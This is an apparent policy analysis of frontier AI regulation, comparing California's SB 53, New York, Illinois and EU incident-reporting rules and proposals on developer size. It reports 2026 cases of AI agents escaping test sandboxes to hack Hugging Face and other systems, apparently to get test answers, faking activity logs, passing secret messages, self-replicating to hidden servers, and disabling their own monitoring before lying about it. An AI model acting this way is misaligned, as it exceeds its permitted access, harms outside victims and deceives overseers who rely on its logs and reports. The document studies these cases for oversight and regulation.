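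### Testing for deception

Training a model to do its best doesn't work when testing for deception, because regulators mainly need to know whether it deceives when nobody asks it to. Further training could change that tendency, and testers would then be measuring the effect of their own training. The Code requires signatories to report related limitations, such as when training a model on examples of dishonesty makes later misconduct harder to identify.

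A safety margin is not much better, since it relies on a model changing gradually. The attack rate in AISI's simulated challenges fell sharply between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and another update could presumably raise it again just as quickly.

Outside testers can help by using tests that the developer has never used in training and basing them on records of real work, which makes them harder for a model to recognise as tests. Access to a model's activations may eventually show what it is concealing, but results from AISI's auditing game suggest that regulators should not rely on it yet.

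Monitoring a model in real use is more promising. The model may still suspect a test, but the people and consequences are real, and there are many more cases to examine. Monitors should compare what an agent reports with records it can't change, such as the cloud provider's bill for the rented server in the earlier example. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning is easier to evade. Monitoring finds deception only after it has happened, so it can support a duty to restrict or withdraw a model but is a poor basis for deciding whether to release it in the first place.

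Developers would have great difficulty proving that a model is honest if the burden of proof were on them here too. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety. A developer can more easily show that a dishonest model could do little damage because it can't change its own logs, approve its own code or reach the internet unsupervised.

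A legal threshold should therefore depend on whether a model can evade its monitoring, as in OpenAI's middle tier, and on how much access the model has. Google's rule is less cautious because it lets the company accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. That judgement is the one most likely to be wrong if a model behaves well only during tests.

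## Size of the developer as a trigger

Compute thresholds and capability tests both apply to models, and developers release new models every few months. The group of companies that build the most advanced models changes much less often. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that legislators should therefore place duties on the few companies that spend the most on AI development, an approach they call entity-based regulation.

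### Why regulate the company?

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to making use the main trigger, for much the same reasons as those in the mismatch argument. They add that rules on use make especially little sense when the user is the victim, as when a model defrauds the person it works for. Such rules would also require legislators to predict the risks of an enormous range of uses, and could burden far more companies than rules for developers would. The paper's example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about access to jobs, credit and other services. The bill defined those decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media.

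Besides the weaknesses of compute thresholds, the paper raises two problems with using models as the trigger. A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", which is difficult when developers constantly retrain existing models, combine them and add tools to them. If duties begin when a developer finds a dangerous ability, developers have a reason not to look for one. Compulsory tests can reduce that incentive, but a developer could still run them half-heartedly.

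Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews risky decisions. In another of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly autonomous model with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge. A regulator who assessed each model separately could miss the danger of letting them work together.

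Financial regulation is the main precedent. US regulators impose different requirements on banks and other financial institutions according to characteristics such as size, whereas drug regulation applies to individual products. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the difference arises because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while little a company does after shipping a pill will make the pill riskier. They consider advanced AI closer to banking, because a widely used system needs continuous monitoring and faces new kinds of attack.

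The comparison works well for a closed model, which stays on its developer's servers and depends on the developer's security. An open-weight model is more like the pill, except that anyone who downloads the model can alter it.

The paper's sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies work at the frontier of AI. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold and to be easier for legislators without technical expertise to update.

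### California's two tiers of developer

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, classifies developers by both training compute and revenue. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All revenue counts, so a small AI lab that trained such a model and belonged to a big retailer would qualify even if the lab itself earned nothing.

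| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about compliance with its own framework |
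| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of the risks of internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses |

The company must explain in its framework how it sets capability thresholds, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside evaluators and secures unreleased weights. It chooses the thresholds itself, and it can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But while a commitment is in the framework, the company is legally required to keep it, which is a real change from the voluntary policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

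### What counts as catastrophic

The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
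- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The duties apply even if no one has died, because the developer has to assess foreseeable risks of such harm. But the size condition still excludes a lot. The coding agent in the earlier example evaded its user's control when it copied itself to a rented server and hid the copy. If its developer could show that such copies would do little more than run up cloud bills, the developer's framework would not have to cover them.

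The term "single incident" is also hard to apply to replication, since copies can cause harm in many places over a long time. Suppose a replicating model does $5 million of damage at each of 300 companies over several months. The total is $1.5 billion, but the developer could argue that there were 300 incidents, each far below the limit. Legislators could avoid this by requiring that the harm from all copies of a model be added together.

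Deception counts only indirectly. The definition of theft includes theft by false pretences, so a model that lies to obtain property could qualify if the losses were large enough. A model that misleads its developer could qualify by evading the developer's control, but only if the potential harm is large enough.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. According to ARI, a US advocacy group, the bill the legislature first passed required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The March 2026 amendments brought the law closer to California's, which relies mainly on disclosure. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that both states use a $500 million revenue threshold, but that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in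 California. It also lists a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk and a minimum of $100 million in compute costs for New York, but these figures appear to come from the original text.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It adopts California's definitions and New York's 72-hour deadline, and is the first of the three state laws to require independent audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an audit until 2028. From then on, they must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance and internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety and must explain each way the company fell short. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the state.

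An auditor can check whether a company tested its models for replication as often as it promised, but the audit measures compliance with a law that lets the company decide how demanding its promises are. The penalties are modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine for the provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

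### Unreleased models and the lab itself

The main advantage of regulating the developer is that duties can apply before a model is released and can cover everything the company does with it. In the EU, lawyers can still argue about whether a model that a developer keeps for itself is on the market. SB 53 avoids this argument by requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

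This matters a great deal for self-exfiltration, because a closed model's weights are on systems that its developer controls. An agent that helps with the company's research may have more access to those systems than any customer's agent would. SB 53 requires the framework to cover the security of unreleased weights against transfer by "internal or external parties". A company could read "internal parties" to mean only its staff. Including its AI agents would be safer, as the EU's Code of Practice does when it treats models as potential insider threats.

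Regulating the company could also help with deception, because many of the best safeguards are outside the model. A law could require companies to prevent agents from editing their own logs, or to have a person review changes an agent makes to the monitoring software. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a misaligned model could help build its successors or oversee the company's cybersecurity, spreading one failure to other systems. The three state laws let each company decide which of these controls it needs.

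The state still gets most of its information from the developer. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer whose model sandbagged its tests would usually have this defence. The summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law, so outside researchers can't check them for mistakes.

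### A small company with a very capable model

A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer, so it must publish a basic report when it releases the model and report critical incidents. It doesn't have to write a framework or tell the state how it uses the model internally, even if the model is as good at copying itself as a larger rival's.

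Spending would be a better measure than revenue in this case. At the speed in the European Commission's example, 10,000 H100 chips would take about 234 days to reach 10^26 operations. That is roughly 56 million chip-hours, which would cost about $112 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A company that crosses California's 10^26 threshold has probably spent around $100 million on that model alone, even if it has no customers. A $100 million spending threshold would cover that company, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold might not.

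None of these thresholds would catch a start-up that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they "do not have any very good answer". They suggest using frontier models to help defend critical infrastructure. That would also help against replication, since copies need machines they can break into or rent.

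### A published open-weight model

Qwen3.6-27B, the small model that copied itself across three continents, comes from Alibaba, whose revenue is far above $500 million. But training the model probably took far fewer than 10^26 operations. Even if another model made Alibaba a large frontier developer under SB 53, its framework would have to cover only its frontier models and could leave out Qwen3.6-27B.

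A purely entity-based law could cover small models that can replicate themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company regularly disclose any major new ability or dangerous propensity in the models it trains, stores or deploys, whatever their size. This is one of the best arguments for their approach, because compute thresholds miss small replicators. The duty would have to apply before the company publishes a model, though, because most people running copies afterwards would spend far too little to meet a spending threshold. A US state might also struggle to enforce the duty against a company in China.

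### A company that splits itself up

SB 53 adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a developer with $600 million in revenue couldn't get under the law's revenue threshold by splitting into two subsidiaries with $300 million each.

The affiliate rule applies to revenue but not to compute, which may leave a loophole. If one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another continues training it with the same amount, the finished model exceeds the compute threshold, but on a literal reading neither subsidiary has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A court might well reject this arrangement. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that company, labour and banking law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that an attempt at evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

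Outsourcing is harder to stop. If a large developer pays an independent start-up to do risky research, the start-up may be below every threshold because the two companies aren't under common control.

### Proposals that go further

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes much stricter federal rules for frontier developers. He calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

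California legislators introduced two bills with some of the same ideas on 7 December 2026: Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, and Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Neither is law, and both could change considerably. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 and that Attorney General Rob Bonta supports the proposals.

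| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) | SB 27 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Size test for the strictest duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development | Over $1 billion on it in the past 12 months |
| Main duties | Follow a published framework; report on internal use | Assess risks before internal use and release; accept evaluators chosen by the state | Limit the share of compute that goes to research; delay the use of new models in research |
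| New state powers | Civil penalties | Emergency orders, including to suspend training, use or release | Limits on the pace of research; a minimum share of compute for safety |

Both bills measure a developer's size by spending instead of revenue, which would bring in well-funded labs that sell little. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes AB 1 as building on SB 53. In *RTFB*, a reading of both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, as a catastrophic risk.

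AB 1 would do more about deception than existing state laws do. An evaluator working inside the company could compare the company's reports with the underlying records, and might notice that a model behaves differently when it isn't being tested. This depends on evaluators' access and skill. Emergency orders, like the EU's recall orders, would come too late for copies that had already spread.

SB 27 is mainly meant to slow AI development. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain that from April 2027 the largest developers could use only a set percentage of their compute for frontier research and development. They also couldn't use a model to automate this research until a set period after they last changed its weights. The bill currently leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank.

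The delay would keep a new model from doing work that could influence its successors before anyone had studied it properly. But the developer could still sell the model to customers or use it for safety and security work during that time. A model that was good at deceiving its overseers could therefore start helping to protect the company immediately.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they identify several loopholes. Companies could do their research with models below 10^25 operations, which the bill exempts. A new model below that threshold may already outperform an older, larger one whose delay has ended. Start-ups could also do research with the large developers' models, and the results might reach those developers. Independent checks on how companies report their compute use wouldn't start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

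### Too weak, or too convenient for the companies?

ARI mainly objects that SB 53 requires disclosure without verification. The state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so it depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also sets no minimum standard. ARI argues that a company could publish a framework saying it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Governor Gavin Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough."

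Defenders reply that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than such rules can. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report (Ziosi et al., 2026), similarly presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify them. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

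This defence was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Policymakers have since learned a good deal about replication and deception, including that frontier models sometimes attack real targets without being instructed to. Legislators may not know the ideal threshold for replication, but they know enough to require a test for it and some protection against agents that edit their own logs. California's attorney general is already trying to change one company's conduct through a lawsuit rather than legislation. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of being a public nuisance after its agents hacked another AI company. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

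Other critics worry that large AI companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. From a different political direction, Karpf welcomes regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public when Amodei first proposed slowing down.

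Regulatory capture usually produces rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals can't. A size trigger largely avoids this because it exempts the small rivals. Mowshowitz makes this point about AB 1 and SB 27, whose meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. The current laws are more open to Karpf's criticism, since they let the companies write the frameworks that the state then enforces. The pool of independent experts is also small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser OpenAI, and another writer the California office that receives the companies' reports. State-assigned evaluators and minimum standards would reduce the companies' influence if the state can recruit enough people who understand the models and don't plan to work for their developers.

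The Trump administration opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. As of December 2026, no member of Congress has formally introduced the draft.

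## Incidents as a trigger

Compute thresholds, capability tests and size limits all require someone to forecast which models or companies will be dangerous. An incident trigger avoids the need for a forecast because the duty begins when a model does something such as breaking into another company's servers or switching off the software that monitors it, regardless of the purpose its developer sold it for.

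California has long required hacked companies to disclose data breaches. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that no comparable rule requires AI developers to tell the public when their models escape. The frontier AI laws do require developers to report some incidents to the government, and several cases in 2026 tested how those laws define an incident.

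### California's four kinds of incident

Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
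- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer, under several conditions.

The first three kinds of incident all require harm. Suppose a frontier model copies its weights to an overseas server and runs there, and its developer can't switch it off. This is autonomous replication and, on most definitions, loss of control. But if nobody has been hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer, the developer doesn't have to report it to the state.

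Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

Developers have only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, when an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. New York and Illinois have the shorter 72-hour deadline, but *AI Goes Off Script*, an article by Fischer and Presta (2026) for the think tank CEPA, notes that both states use essentially the same definition as California. The shorter deadline therefore doesn't apply to incidents that the definition leaves out.

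### The deception clause

The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require injury or damage, and it is unusual in mentioning deception. Each of its elements narrows what it covers.

The model must first use "deceptive techniques", which the law does not define. Fake entries in an activity log or a false answer to an engineer's question would presumably count. A lie that fails should count too, because the model only has to use the techniques. In this respect the clause is better than the EU Code's definition of deception, which refers to producing false beliefs.

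The clause covers a model's deception only when it is directed against the developer, which excludes lies to customers, outside testers and strangers. It doesn't cover the identities that Claude Mythos 5 invented in AISI's July test, because they were aimed at a volunteer. It also doesn't cover the coding agent in the earlier example, which hid its copy from an engineer at a customer's company. Legislators had some reason for this limit, since a developer can't see everything its customers' agents do. But they could still have required a developer to report the deception of a customer once the developer learned of it.

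The deception must also serve "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. An agent that falsely reports finishing a task has lied, but usually not about a safety control. The word "to" suggests a purpose, so a developer could argue that its model was only trying to finish the task. A court could reasonably infer the purpose from what the false statement would achieve, as courts often must when judging people.

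The clause then excludes conduct in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, the developers who tested most carefully for deception would have the most incidents to report. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The wording supports a narrower reading that would not exclude that test, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking.

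The last element is the hardest to satisfy. The deception must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so the law's high minimum for catastrophic harm applies. The law does not specify a baseline for the increase. If a developer's own assessment already assumed that the model might evade monitoring, the developer could argue that an evasion did not increase the risk. A developer that anticipated evasion might therefore have less to report than one that did not.

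This element also requires a forecast, which an incident trigger is supposed to make unnecessary. The developer has to decide within 15 days whether a faked log makes a disaster more likely, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it doesn't. Legislators could delete the element and let the state judge how serious the deception was.

According to the law firm O'Melveny, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report the same incidents but apparently face no such penalty if they don't.

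### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
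- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This covers more than California's law because it has no 50-person or billion-dollar minimum and includes indirect harm. But it also depends on harm, and it mentions neither deception nor replication.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents too. Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding. The Code of Practice also includes such breaches, and sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

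| What the incident led to | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration of a model's weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The EU's rules differ greatly from California's when a closed model copies itself out of its developer's systems. A company that has signed the Code has promised to report this to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody is hurt. That promise does not cover an open-weight model that copies itself to a rented server, because it has neither stolen secret weights nor broken into anything. The Code's list also leaves out a model that deceives its developer without causing a breach or one of the other listed harms.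 The EU's reporting rules are therefore stronger than California's on replication but, at least on paper, weaker on deception.

### The events of 2026

In the best-known case, OpenAI disclosed in July that agents in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. Citing METR's independent report, it added that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test.

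Two other OpenAI cases date from May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent security researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim about the flaw. In the other case, agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

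In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has since apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner.

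Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes a similar incident at Google, in which a Gemini model accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test after guessing login details that it believed were within the test's scope.

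Anthropic also disclosed in October that a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form had found the real one and submitted it instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) counts 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The State Department processed none of them.

The last case involved no outside victim. ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026) that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

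The table shows how both sets of rules apply to these events. Except for California's position on Hugging Face, the entries are judgements about how the rules' wording would probably apply.

| Event | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems (May) | No: no injury, and no known deception of OpenAI | Doubtful, unless the agents caused a serious breach | No formal report to the AI Office |
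| German website (May) | No, for the same reasons | Doubtful | No report to the AI Office |
| Medicare portal (June) | No: no injury | Arguably, as a cyberattack under the Code | Told Australia a month after discovery |
| Hugging Face (July) | No, according to state officials; arguable because of the faked logs | Probably, as a cyberattack under the Code; lawyers disagree about the Act itself | Notified the AI Office and published an account |
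| Anthropic's three organisations | No: no injury | Arguably, under the Code | Published an account and gave the AI Office documents voluntarily |
| Gemini's three companies | No: no injury | Arguably, under the Code | Told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked |
| Visa forms (May and August) | No | No | Anthropic told the US government |
| Weakened monitoring (October) | The closest fit to the deception clause, but OpenAI could deny an increase in catastrophic risk | Probably not: no breach or listed harm | OpenAI published an account |

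The last row shows the problem most clearly. An agent weakened its developer's monitoring and then lied about it, which is very close to what people mean by deceiving an overseer, yet neither law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about the incident.

Nobody outside the government can check whether a company has filed a report in California, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year. If Cal OES applies the threshold to other cases as it did to Hugging Face, the first summary may cover almost no incidents.

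### How officials responded

At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that legislators had not meant the law to cover every security breach at an AI company. This is a fair reading of the law's purpose, but it doesn't explain why faked logs and hundreds of agents attacking another company did not meet the deception clause.

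State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September, amid alarm over the incidents, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but wanted it strengthened after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

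No federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force nevertheless said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents. Criminal law does not fill the gap either. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, a requirement that is hard to apply when an agent acts on its own.

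The EU has gone further. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported on 31 July that the Commission was already speaking to both companies. On 9 October, the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. The AI Office also sent both companies formal requests for information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the requests' topics as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

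In November, the Commission asked the companies further questions, which are summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Officially, it confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

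Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the rules' first enforcement test. The outcome may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that how it applies is unclear when a model escapes from a test that was meant to be contained. Commission officials reportedly think the exemption stops protecting a company once its agents affect people outside the lab, though some lawyers disagree.

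The officials have the better argument in substance, because a developer's intention to run a closed test does not protect the people whose systems an agent breaks into. The exemption may also be irrelevant to some of the models. KQED names GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" among those that attacked Hugging Face. That wording suggests that Sol was already on the market. If so, OpenAI would have had duties for Sol anyway, including assessing the risk that it would escape.

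Commentators also disagree about whether the breach was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta consider this unclear because the breach caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report it, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face but not about RubyGems or the German website. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty narrowly. The Commission could settle much of this by stating, in the Act's own terms, that a break-in by a model is reportable regardless of the damage it causes, or by asking legislators to say so.

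### Do incidents come too late?

An incident trigger applies only after a first accident. That is tolerable for many products, such as cars, because the manufacturer can recall faulty ones. It is much less tolerable for autonomous replication, because there may be no way to recall an AI system's copies of itself.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a replicator on cheap devices might take days to double. If the number of copies doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one copy would become two within New York's 72-hour deadline, about three within the Code's five days and 32 within California's 15 days. These deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it. A report might still help defenders find the copies, but it would not prevent the spread.

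Deception creates a different problem, because a model that deceives its developer may also hide the incident. OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. The victim detected that attack, and outside researchers revealed the RubyGems case. A duty to report what it discovers gives a company little reason to look harder. An incident rule therefore also needs a monitoring rule that requires logs the model can't edit.

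These are good reasons not to rely on incidents alone, but incidents are still useful as a trigger because the first is rarely the worst. In the 2026 cases, models escaped from tests, entered other organisations' systems and tampered with monitoring, but as far as is publicly known, none set up lasting copies of itself. Each case gave developers and regulators who heard about it a chance to fix something before a more capable model tried the same thing.

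Sceptics about rogue AI can accept this too. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the failures came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and that cybersecurity standards that are years old would have prevented them. Thallam still thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime. Reports would be especially useful if the cause was poor isolation, because other developers could check their own test environments for the same faults within days.

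### Reporting near misses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends making developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would deal with the two largest gaps in the current rules, the requirement of harm and the doubt about tests. For replication and deception, a legislator could define a near miss as any of the following, if nobody had authorised it:

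- a model runs, or tries to run, a copy of itself on a machine outside its developer's or deployer's control;
- a model gains access to a system that belongs to someone else;
- a model disables, weakens or falsifies the records or monitoring that people use to oversee it.

None of these requires an injury, a view about the model's motives or an estimate of catastrophic risk. The third would cover the October case and the faked logs at OpenAI. Behaviour that testers had asked for in a sealed environment would count only if it spread beyond that environment, regardless of the test's purpose.

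The main drawback is the volume of reports. Agents constantly do unexpected things, and a small state office could receive thousands of reports about minor errors, such as opening the wrong folder. The number of serious cases seems manageable so far. Faisal reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, cited more than 20 loss-of-control incidents across the leading labs in 2026. A law could require a report within 72 hours for the most serious cases, such as a copy that is still running, and a quarterly list for the rest. Ziosi and colleagues also treat triage as one of the choices that will shape how well California's law works.

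But a single incident can involve many victims. According to Faisal, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations in October that its agents might have accessed their systems. Current frontier laws mainly require developers to report to the state, but Australia's experience suggests that developers should also have to tell victims promptly, through a channel that someone monitors.

### Who investigates

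A developer's own report gives its view of what went wrong. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face breach, since no law required it to. But Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised their report but said it hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures".

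GovAI proposes compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants the law to specify which data developers must keep. Investigators need this data because they can't learn much from logs that the company has deleted or the agents have rewritten. Requiring an independent copy of the logs may be the most useful single measure against deception.

GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution, meaning ways to trace an agent's actions to the company that runs it. Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. A victim that can quickly identify the developer can ask it to shut the agents down, which is more useful during an attack than any later report. This works only for agents whose operator cooperates, since a criminal would remove the identifying marks.

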